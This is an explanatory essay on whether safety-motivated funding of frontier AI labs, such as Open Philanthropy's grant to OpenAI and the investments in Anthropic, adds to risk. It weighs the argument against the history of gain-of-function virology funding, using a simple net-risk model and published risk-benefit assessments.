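# When funding frontier AI labs for the sake of safety adds to the risk: the arguments, tested against gain-of-function research

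## Gain-of-function research, frontier AI labs and why they are compared

Some funders try to reduce a danger by paying the people whose work produces it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has paid virologists to make a dangerous virus more transmissible, in the hope that the results would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Donors and investors who fear advanced artificial intelligence have funded the companies building it, in the hope that those companies would build it more safely. Critics of both say the money adds to the danger. They share the funders' aim, so the disagreement is about what the money causes and what would have happened without it.

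The virology dispute is older and much better documented. Since 2011 it has led to a voluntary moratorium, two suspensions of federal funding, an official comparison of risks and benefits, several systems of review and, in July 2026, a ban on federal money for the most dangerous work. Premises that sound plausible for AI can often be checked against this record, and premises about virology can sometimes be checked against experience with AI.

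### What gain-of-function research is

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for US lawmakers, defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur in nature, and biologists induce them for many largely uncontroversial purposes. In policy debates, the phrase usually means only research that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

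The two meanings still cause disputes. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, attributes the dispute to their different definitions. Paul meant work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that met the government's threshold for special review.

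### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The phrase entered politics with two NIH-funded projects on H5N1, a bird flu virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds, but it rarely passed from person to person. Health officials feared that it might evolve to do so easily. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people.

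According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the teams were looking for genetic markers of spread among mammals so that public health agencies could watch for them. Supporters of such work also expect it to help with vaccines, because viruses mutate constantly and people who know which changes are likely can prepare for them.

Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press seized on the story, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *Science* and *Nature* were each considering one of the papers. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, unanimously recommended that they publish only after removing key details. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought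 the expected benefits did not justify the risk that someone might use the details to build a weapon. This risk worried the board more than the chance of an accident.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself and voted for publication, unanimously for a revised version of one paper and by twelve votes to six for the other. Fauci and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, had funded the research, and Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that they argued at the meeting for full publication.

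Until the summer of 2014, the dispute was mostly about what to publish. Then federal laboratories reported a series of lapses: a possible exposure of staff to anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and a mild flu sample contaminated with deadly H5N1. None involved an engineered pandemic virus, but they happened at institutions whose safety procedures should have been among the best anywhere. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues and governments to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential, that researchers could do it safely, and that its unpredictable results made any risk-benefit analysis hard to get right. The dispute was now about whether the work should go ahead at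 all, which the government could influence mainly through funding.

### From moratorium to funding ban

The main steps, one by the researchers and the rest by the federal government, were these:

- January 2012: 39 flu researchers announce a voluntary 60-day moratorium on this kind of H5N1 work; it lasts a year.
- October 2014: the White House pauses federal funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
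- December 2017: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopts a framework for pre-funding review and ends its part of the pause.
- May 2024: the White House issues a broader oversight policy, due to take effect a year later.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump signs an executive order suspending federal funding until a stricter policy exists.
- 20 July 2026: the White House approves that policy, which bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research".

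The researchers who began the moratorium had mixed reasons. In their letter, they wrote about giving governments time to find solutions, but Fouchier acknowledged the same day that they also feared a government would move to stop the work, as CIDRAP News reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

The later entries follow from COVID-19. The pandemic began in Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology had used NIH money for coronavirus research. Whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory remains unsettled; five years on, Epstein found no definitive evidence either way. Suspicion of a laboratory origin turned a dispute among specialists into a partisan one. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that the president implied at the signing that such work could have caused the pandemic.

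The 2025 order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to start. NIH then withdrew its notice on how it would apply that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 180 days to write their rules for the 2026 ban, and the 2025 suspension of borderline projects continues until those rules and a new review body are in place.

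All the federal measures on the list govern only work that the government pays for. Stopping privately funded work would take new legislation, or at least new regulations under an existing law. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. That figure covers all such research, not just the disputed kind.

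### Frontier labs and the money behind them

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects instead of doing a single task. The labs that count as frontier labs change as models improve, and a funder may back a lab before it becomes one.

Comparisons between AI and biology are older than the frontier AI labs. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which involve recombining genes in the laboratory, and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes that meeting as an inspiration for later calls for caution over both gain-of-function research and AI. In both fields, a serious failure would harm many people who never agreed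 to the work.

The earliest large case of safety-motivated funding dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded in 2015. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few industry groups that were working explicitly towards "transformative AI", were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also said that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the technology. This is capability work, which makes models able to do more, as distinct from work that makes them safer.

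Four years later the recipient was Anthropic, a new company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, an early sale of shares to investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, also took part, as did other investors, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company didn't publish individual amounts, so safety-motivated funders put in at most $124 million, and possibly much less.

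The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested the most, but it is the least certain to belong in this group. Its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, led Anthropic's next funding round in 2022, in which FTX paid $500 million for non-voting shares, four times the total raised in the earlier round. FTX is included because Bankman-Fried had backed several efforts to reduce the risk that AI might wipe out humanity (Fortune, 2025), but the exchange could equally have been after profit. FTX collapsed later that year, and the sale of most of its stake in 2024 raised $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers.

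An NIH virology grant funds a described project, and a reviewer can ask whether that project is worth its risk. General support for a lab, or the purchase of its shares, goes into a budget that covers both safety and capability work. Anthropic said in 2021 that it would spend the money on large-scale systems that were steerable, interpretable and robust, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Amodei's description covers both kinds of work, so it would be hard to tell from it which dollars paid for safety and which for capability.

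### Grants, investments and partnerships

People debating these cases often treat three different relationships as one. In an unconditional grant, the funder gives money, asks for nothing back and has no say in how the recipient spends it. In an investment, the funder receives shares, and so a claim on future profits. In a partnership without capital, a safety organisation advises a lab, tests its models or trains its staff.

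None of the main AI cases is a purely unconditional grant. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was general support, not restricted to particular projects, but it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. A critic can still reply that OpenAI could spend the money on capability work, whatever the funder intended.

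Investments differ from donations because the funder may get the money back with a profit and spend it on safety. An assessment of such an investment should count that later giving. But the profit isn't guaranteed, and nothing ensures that it will go to safety. The FTX stake gained a great deal of value, and the gain went to creditors. Unlike a donor, an investor also has a personal interest in the lab's growth.

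In virology, laboratories can receive help without receiving a grant. Undark reports that American biosafety experts had helped train staff at the Wuhan institute, separately from the NIH money that reached it. Such training might make a laboratory safer or might give it a reputation it had not earned, and it matters little who else would have paid for it. The NIH grant required the researchers to stop the work and report back if any altered virus grew beyond a set limit.

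### The argument for net harm

Put together from both disputes, the case that safety-motivated funding does more harm than good has five premises:

1. The benefit does not require the dangerous work. Virologists could prepare for pandemics by safer means, such as computer modelling or vaccines that work against many strains. Safety researchers could study AI without helping anyone to build stronger models.
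2. The added risk is large. An engineered virus could escape or be misused and start a pandemic; a dangerous AI capability that arrives earlier leaves less time to prepare for it.
3. The money would not have come anyway. Without this funder, the work would have happened later, on a smaller scale or not at all.
4. Rivals speed up in response. One team's advance, or one company's new funding, prompts others to move faster, so the effect reaches well beyond the recipient.
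5. The influence gained is weak. A board seat, a grant condition or a friendly relationship does not change what the recipient does when safety conflicts with its other aims.

Critics do not need all five premises. If the added risk is large enough and the funder's money was decisive, a grant can do harm even if no rival reacts. Refuting one premise does not always justify the grant, either. Even if protective knowledge can be obtained only through dangerous work, it might be worth less than the risk of getting it. The third premise affects the argument most broadly. If another backer had been ready to give the same sum on the same day, the funder's money would have changed neither the risk nor the research. The case for or against the grant would then depend on the funder's influence, any financial return and what the other backer would have demanded.

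The premises also differ in strength between the two fields. Only a handful of American laboratories do the riskiest pathogen work, and NIH has historically funded it, so it is harder to argue that the money would have come from elsewhere. That argument is easier to defend for OpenAI, which by Open Philanthropy's account already had significant other sources of money in 2017. The argument that funding brings influence is stronger for virology, because a government agency can attach conditions to a grant and suspend payment across a whole class of research. A minority investor in an AI company, especially one without a vote, can do neither.

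## What it means for a safety grant to do net harm

A grant or investment meant to reduce a risk does net harm if it leaves that risk higher than it would otherwise have been. Its sign is negative in that case, and positive if it lowers the risk on balance.

A safety grant does net harm if it makes the risk the funder set out to reduce higher than it would have been without the money. A lab's models may become much more dangerous in the years after a beneficial grant, because they would have become more dangerous still without it. Other benefits don't count, so if Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI raised the risk of an AI catastrophe, it did net harm, however useful OpenAI's products have been. The grant should be judged by the odds when it was paid, because luck can hide a bad decision. A virology grant that prevents nothing and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic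 counts as net harmful even if no pandemic follows.

Some people who call a grant harmful mean only that it achieved nothing, as when another backer was ready to pay and the funder gained no influence. Such a grant wastes the funder's money but puts nobody in more danger. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called it overwhelmingly likely that almost all AI safety work will turn out not to matter. He said this in the charity's interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025.

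Others mean that the money could have done more good elsewhere. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that funders routinely make this comparison, looking for the study with the best likely return, but seldom weigh a study against doing nothing. The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) combine the two comparisons in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They accept an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits offset the risk and no safer method could bring the same benefits. Only the first condition concerns whether the experiment does more good than harm. An experiment that saves more lives than it takes meets that condition, but it fails the second if a safer one would have saved as many.

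A third group objects to a grant regardless of its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who took the OpenAI board seat that came with the 2017 grant and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that many people consider work at an AI company "inherently unethical", and not necessarily because of its consequences. Someone with that view could accept that backing a lab lowers the risk and still refuse to do it.

### A simple model

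The considerations that decide the sign fit into one sum:

net risk added = (1 − r) × A × c + R − B − G

Risk here means the probability of a catastrophe, in percentage points. The letters stand for:

- r, the replacement share: the fraction of the funder's money that others would have supplied had the funder stayed out
- A, the acceleration: how many months earlier a dangerous capability would arrive if nobody replaced any of the money
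- c: the risk added by each month of lost preparation
- R: the risk added by rivals' reactions
- B: the risk averted by safety work and influence that would not otherwise exist
- G: the risk averted by safety work that the funder pays for out of investment returns, which is zero for a donation

If the total is above zero, the grant has added risk and its sign is negative.

Suppose a grant brings a dangerous capability forward by ten months, but others would have supplied 80% of the money anyway. The funder has then caused about two months of acceleration, and each month does harm c. This assumes every dollar buys the same amount of time, which is rough, since a lab's first million dollars may matter more than its last.

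Four of the critics' five premises correspond to terms in the sum: the added risk is large (high A × c), the money would not have come anyway (low r), rivals speed up (high R), and influence is weak (low B). The remaining premise, that the benefit does not require the dangerous work, has no corresponding term. If it is true, the funder had a better use for the money, but the grant may still have lowered the risk.

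An invented example shows how much the result depends on the inputs. A grant provokes no reaction from rivals, so R is zero. Its safety work, influence and later returns together avert 0.02 percentage points of risk, or two chances in 10,000. If no one else would have supplied the money, the grant would make a dangerous capability arrive half a month earlier. An optimist thinks other investors were ready to step in, and sets r at 0.9 and c at 0.1 points. A pessimist thinks half the money would have been hard to find and preparation time is more valuable, and sets r at 0.5 and c at 0.3 points.

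| r | c (points per month) | Risk added by acceleration | Net risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 | +0.055 |

The grant helps under the optimist's estimates but does harm under the pessimist's. The two agree about the lab, the quality of its safety work and the half-month of acceleration, and neither's guess about the other two inputs is unreasonable. The middle rows show that the pessimist's r alone is enough to make the grant harmful, though only just, while the pessimist's c alone is not. Even under the optimist's estimates, the grant would do harm if rivals' reactions added more than 0.015 points.

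The inputs also depend on each other, and it is easy to change one in a funder's favour and forget to adjust the rest. If other investors would have supplied 90% of the money, some of them might have paid for the same safety work, and that part of the work doesn't belong in B. When r is high, a critic should usually lower R, because rivals would have reacted to the other investors' money too.

Even the sign of c is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period takes 18 months. The danger rises with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level. Slowing down gives researchers more knowledge at each level but also means more months of exposure to its dangers.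 If the extra exposure outweighs the extra knowledge, speeding up reduces the risk. This possibility matters most for money that shortens the dangerous period. A grant made years earlier brings the whole period forward without shortening it. That leaves less time to prepare but doesn't reduce exposure, so c is probably above zero for such a grant.

The model fits virology less well, because an engineered virus might never have arisen naturally. For an NIH grant, the chance of a release multiplied by the damage it would do makes more sense than A × c. The replacement share still matters, because another funder might have paid for the same experiment.

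### Differential progress

A funder who doubts they can estimate all six quantities may want a simpler test. The usual candidate is differential progress, the idea that what matters is how much safety improves relative to capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and turns this idea into practical advice for researchers. An "x-risk", or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

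Safety and capability often rise together. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, makes the model more accurate and more robust. Safety work can also raise capability. Researchers often describe training a model on users' preferences as safety work, but users prefer smarter models, so the training tends to make the model smarter. A better score on a safety test therefore doesn't show that anyone is safer.

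Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two imaginary improvements on an existing model. One raises only the model's safety score, while the other also raises its general capability, an increase they call a "capabilities externality". They consider the second improvement's effect on overall safety unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They ask researchers to measure both safety and capability and show that the balance between them has improved, and they advise more cautious researchers to avoid raising general capability at all.

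Their example is anomaly detection, which means recognising when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are generally better at it, but some methods improve it with little effect on accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same standard to publicity, arguing that developers should not claim to have improved safety unless they have made differential progress.

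Safety-motivated funders of labs often rely on the argument that the people with the best motives should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika also respond to this argument. They think it highly doubtful that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even with such a lead, they argue, racing would not necessarily reduce the risk more than spending the same resources on safety research.

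A grant can pass the test of differential progress, though, by improving the balance between safety and capability work, and still add risk. In another invented case, an industry spends $1 billion a year on capability and $100 million on safety, the same ten-to-one proportion that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes for a lab's computing power at full speed. A grant to an unusually careful lab adds $80 million of capability work and $20 million of safety work, which raises safety spending from 10% of capability spending to just over 11%. Suppose each additional $10 million of capability work adds 0.01 points of risk and each additional $10 million of safety work averts 0.03. The grant then adds 0.08 points and averts 0.06, so total risk goes up.

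The ratio of safety to capability spending improved because the lab spends a quarter as much on safety as on capability, while the industry spends a tenth as much. To lower the total risk, the lab would have had to spend more than a third as much. In an industry that spends little on safety, a lab can beat the average and still spend far too little to lower the total risk.

Total risk can also rise when nobody has paid for capability work. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a method for making AI models more transparent and easier to control, and includes its authors' answers to a questionnaire about risk. They write that the method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. That looks like differential progress, but they also acknowledge that people may become less worried about deceptive models, which could encourage developers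 or countries to race harder.

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has made this into a general argument, which appears in *Quotes*, a forum post that collects recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. Company leaders and policymakers can easily understand some safety problems, and they are unlikely to allow a system's release until those are solved. Other problems are obscure enough to overlook. Solving the obvious ones therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. In the model's terms, pure safety work can have its own acceleration.

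The argument works only if a lab's leaders would hold back a system because of a problem they can see. If they would release it anyway, solving the problem is simply a gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a similar worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security. They replied that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, and advised the field to be on guard in future. That reply becomes weaker as more companies set up safety teams.

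The test also leaves out rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) formally models developers racing to build a new system. In the model, when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring developers' capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners. Money for a lab that is behind could have this effect even if the lab itself spends generously on safety. Differential progress is a good way to choose between research projects, because one project barely changes the speed of the field, but it is a weaker guide to a grant large enough to add a competitor.

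### What to do when the sign is unknown

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people working on AI safety could now be 60% confident that a project would help, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought even 51% was too high and suggested "50+ε%", meaning barely above even odds. His example was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A promising method might draw researchers away from one that would have worked, or convince people that the problem was solved when it wasn't. He still thinks the work is worth doing. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the work but hardly a reason to discount his admission that it could do harm.

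A funder should weigh how much a grant might help or harm as well as how likely each is, because the harm may be larger than the help. The standard approach is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. The invented grant above cuts the risk by 0.015 points on the optimist's inputs and adds 0.055 points on the pessimist's. A funder who is 70% sure that the optimist is right should still refuse, since the grant adds 0.006 points of risk on average. The funder would have to be about 79% sure for the grant to be worth making.

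*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned during the funding pause, works through a larger hypothetical case. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that H5N1 evolves naturally into a pandemic strain and kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. The research has a 50% chance of producing measures that would cut the toll of such a pandemic to 40 million, which lowers the expected toll from natural pandemics to 7 million. Accidents and misuse add 2.66 million expected deaths, mostly from a one-in-a-thousand chance that a strain worse than the natural one gets out and kills a billion people or more. The total with the research is 9.66 million, so maximising expected value favours doing it.

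The margin is 340,000 lives, and it would vanish if accidents and misuse were 13% more likely. No one can estimate such chances that precisely. Selgelid concludes that the method would be impractical for decisions about this research, because it requires a list of every possible outcome and a probability for each. In *Quotes*, the compiler is similarly sceptical that anyone can call an AI safety intervention positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgement.

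Another objection is that, even with perfect estimates, an average gain may not justify the risk of a large loss. Selgelid imagines one roll of a die that costs the player $100,000 on a six and pays $20,001 on any other number. On average the player gains 83 cents. Almost everyone would refuse, since many people would have a one-in-six chance of losing their home.

A funder could instead refuse any grant with a large enough possible downside. The strictest version of this rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rules out the research in Selgelid's example, where the worst case is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. He objects that maximin ignores how likely the worst cases are and how much good the funder gives up to avoid them. It also may not help a funder decide whether to back an AI lab, because if a catastrophe is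 possible either way, both choices have the same worst outcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which forbid anything that might be seriously dangerous. He argues that inaction might be seriously dangerous too. His own version applies only to catastrophes that are likely enough, so the funder would still have to estimate probabilities.

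Waiting can be a better form of caution than refusal. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. Development can't be undone, so restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous, though it also delays the benefits. A funder faces a similar asymmetry, because money withheld this year is still available next year, while nobody can withdraw a capability once it exists. Paying in instalments preserves some of that option, provided that the funder is free to stop. But the analogy leaves out the chance that a funder who waits will lose influence, since a young lab may offer a board seat that an established one would not.

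The remaining option is to prefer grants whose net effect is clearly positive, such as safety research that does little for general capability. Wiblin thought that some work on alignment, security and the inner workings of models had reached 60/40 odds of doing more good than harm over the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky largely agreed that a narrower aim makes such confidence more reasonable, and suggested farm animal welfare or global poverty to anyone who wants a small but robustly positive effect. He added that even giving out malaria nets comes close to 50/50 counting effects on all future generations. A grant's net effect is therefore clear only for a particular risk and a limited period, and the funder has to choose both beforehand.

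For most donors worried about AI, this last policy looks the most sensible, because they can usually find safety work to fund outside the labs. The case for it would weaken if backing a lab were the only way to get a much larger reduction in risk. Declining a grant also requires less certainty than banning the work. Selgelid similarly argues that censorship needs stronger grounds than refusing funds, because censorship interferes directly with scientific freedom.

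### Risk without consent

Funders of dangerous research impose risks on people who don't know that a decision is being made. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) raised this objection in comments to the US government on experiments that could enhance pandemic pathogens. It wrote that all Americans could be harmed, yet they have not consented to the risk and most have never heard of it, although their taxes often pay for the work.

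American rules for medical research do not close this gap. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, researchers must tell participants the risks of a study, and participants may refuse, but the rules set no specific limit on the risk to everyone else and do not require those people's consent. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, argue that the principles protecting research subjects should extend to research that threatens the public. They draw on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The Code requires that an experiment produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide, and that its risk be in proportion to the humanitarian benefit. An experiment could lower the total risk of a pandemic and still break these rules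 if a safer method would have worked as well.

Consent is harder to extend, because nobody could ask everyone a pandemic might reach. As Selgelid points out, ordinary life would stop if every risk to others needed their agreement. Drivers, for example, endanger the residents of a street without asking them. Selgelid discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's answer, which is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving mostly meets that condition, since drivers and pedestrians both gain from roads. Selgelid finds the condition too strict, because a small unfairness might be worth a very large benefit, and would treat fairness as a matter of degree. He also suggests that democratic decisions could stand in for individual consent.

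On Hansson's view, the lack of consent matters less if a grant lowers the risk for everyone exposed to it. Virology may not meet that condition. The bioethicist Alta Charo has argued that the benefits of gain-of-function research go disproportionately to richer people and countries with better health care, while an escaped virus could spread anywhere. The danger of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be shared evenly, and so would the benefit of a grant that made it less likely. The objection about consent is strongest when no one knows whether the grant raises or lowers the risk, because the funder is then risking other people's lives on its own guesses about r and c. A government that funds virology answers to voters in one of the countries at risk, while a private donor or investor in a frontier lab doesn't answer to the public.

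Karnofsky's defence of working at a lab does not answer this objection. He accepts that it is wrong to join in something, such as littering, that everyone would be better off stopping, but he denies that AI is such a case. He argues that too many developers do not want to slow down, and that they would be glad to see a careful competitor leave. If he is right, staying out would prevent little of the risk. But that would not show that the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it, or that a funder may decide for them.

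## Whether protection requires making the danger first

A funder who puts other people at risk without asking them needs a good reason. The usual reason is that nobody can prepare for a danger without studying it, and if the danger does not exist yet, someone has to create it. The first premise of the critics' argument is that safer work could provide the same protection.

### Necessary, useful or the best use of the money

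Defenders of dangerous work make three claims for it, often without separating them. The work is *necessary* if nothing safer could provide the same protection, and *useful* if it provides any protection. It is the *best use of the money* if, after accounting for the risk it adds, it protects people better than anything else the funder could have paid for.

Whether to fund a project usually depends on whether it is the best use of the money. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first is a risky experiment that would answer a question no other method can answer. On average, the answer would save 1,000 lives and accidents would kill 400 people. The second is a safer project to speed up vaccine factories, which would save 800 lives but leave the question open. The experiment is useful on balance, with a net 600 lives saved, and it is necessary for answering the question,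 but the factory project would save 200 more lives. If accidents would kill only 100 people, the experiment would be the better choice, even if a slower method could answer the same question.

Funders make this comparison routinely, and Lipsitch and Galvani add that a safer or more humane alternative is already a normal reason to turn down a biomedical proposal. Yet defenders of dangerous work tend to argue that it is the only way to learn something. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish how much the knowledge is worth or what the same money could have done elsewhere. Some critics make the opposite mistake and treat the fact that the work has not led to a vaccine as proof that it was useless.

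### What making dangerous viruses was supposed to achieve

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments expected benefits for surveillance, vaccines and general preparedness. Health agencies that know the genetic markers can test bird samples for them and act before the virus adapts to people, and manufacturers can develop a vaccine against the likely strain in advance. Officials choosing which animal viruses deserve a vaccine or a stockpile can start with the ones closest to spreading among people.

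Lipsitch and Galvani disputed the claim about surveillance with figures on surveillance at the time. Between 2008 and 2013, governments reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, almost all of it H5N1, involving over five million birds. A major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in that period, and most were over eight months old when they became public. A dangerous variant would probably have spread widely among birds before anyone noticed it.

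Noticing it might not have changed much either. H7N9, another bird flu, was already infecting people in China and had spread through the air between ferrets in the laboratory. Lipsitch and Galvani considered this a much stronger warning than a resemblance to an engineered virus could be, but most of China's live bird markets stayed open. Lipsitch and Galvani also pointed out that the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus. Changes from the engineered strains no longer had the same effect when researchers introduced them into more recent H5N1 viruses. A list of worrying changes might therefore miss some dangerous viruses and raise false alarms about harmless ones.

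Lipsitch and Galvani cited developers who had made many, perhaps all, of their vaccines without a detailed molecular understanding of how the pathogen spreads. An experiment explores only a few of the ways a virus could become transmissible, and results in ferrets do not always apply to people. A stockpiled vaccine might therefore not match the strain that eventually emerged. Lipsitch and Galvani thought that a universal flu vaccine, which would work against many strains, might be a better one to stockpile.

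### Safer ways to the same protection

Some of the alternatives Lipsitch and Galvani proposed carry no risk of infection, such as comparing genetic sequences or modelling viral proteins on a computer. Others use parts of a virus instead of the whole, or study how past pandemic viruses first became able to spread among people. Most people already have some immunity to the descendants of those viruses. The money could also go to antiviral drugs or faster vaccine manufacturing. Lipsitch and Galvani also expected the safer experiments to be cheaper, so researchers could test more variants for the same money.

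Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that fully understanding how flu spreads would eventually require experiments with whole viruses, but they argued that public health can manage with less. So whether an experiment counts as necessary depends on how one describes its purpose. At the time, the health department, HHS, allowed funding for this kind of flu experiment only if no feasible, less risky method could address "the same scientific question". An experiment to find out whether H5N1 can become airborne among mammals easily passes that test, because hardly any other method could answer the question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask whether safer methods could bring the same public health benefit, which means comparing the experiment with measures such as building vaccine factories.

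The HHS test favours applicants because they choose the question, and a narrow enough question makes almost any experiment necessary. The weakness of Lipsitch and Galvani's test is that the safer alternatives may not work either. The universal flu vaccines they hoped for were still in trials. They made a good case that funders should compare the two approaches, but they didn't estimate how many lives either would save, so they didn't show how much better the safer one would be.

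### What Gryphon found irreplaceable

NIH paid for a more systematic comparison during the funding pause that began in 2014. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) presents the results of that study, which Gryphon Scientific conducted on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. To assess the benefits, the team collected the arguments on both sides of the published debate, contacted everyone who had made one, and then checked the arguments with researchers and with specialists in vaccines, drugs, surveillance and preparedness. For each purpose of the research, the team asked whether other methods could do the same job.

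| Purpose of the work | Could other methods replace it? |
|---|---|
| Growing enough flu virus to make vaccines | No, and in the near term nothing else could improve production |
| Developing new antiviral drugs and getting them approved | No |
| Studying coronavirus disease in animals that fall ill as people do | No |
| Testing the safety of live, weakened coronavirus vaccines | No |
| Learning how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Partly, though this work has unique benefits |
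| Deciding which existing drugs to recommend for flu | At least partly |
| Judging which animal flu viruses might cause a pandemic | Largely, since other data contribute more |

Gryphon used "gain of function" broadly enough to include making flu strains that grow well in vaccine factories, and most of its firmest findings concern work that few people had objected to. The experiments that alarmed the Cambridge Working Group, which make animal flu viruses spread better, belong mainly in the last row. Casagrande concluded that such experiments help officials assess the risk of a pandemic and choose viruses for early vaccines. They help most when a virus has just emerged and little else is known about it.

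The study therefore supports the claim that the disputed flu work is useful, but gives little support to the claim that it is necessary. A defender can reply that a newly emerged virus is the case that matters, since an early decision about vaccines could save many lives. That is fair, but someone would have to estimate how often such a decision would depend on these experiments. Gryphon's conclusions about benefits include no estimate of lives saved and no comparison of cost.

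They also describe the technology of 2016. The finding about vaccine production applies only to vaccines made by growing virus, and mRNA vaccines are not made that way. A method may stop being irreplaceable within a decade, or become irreplaceable if a safer one fails.

### What GAO found ten years later

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, returned to the question in January 2026 with *High Risk Research*. The report drew on interviews with eight experts and on articles and reports published between 2019 and 2024. GAO's literature search found 11 relevant sources: seven commentaries, two research articles, an e-book and a news update. GAO added seven policy reports, making an exception to its date range for a 2016 federal report that summarised the study NIH had commissioned.

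It found general agreement that the research had advanced scientific knowledge. Six sources gave examples, and five of these cited the ferret experiments. Seven of the eight experts agreed, although one of the seven called the advances merely incremental.

The experts split four to four on whether the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. One who thought it had helped said that scientists had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

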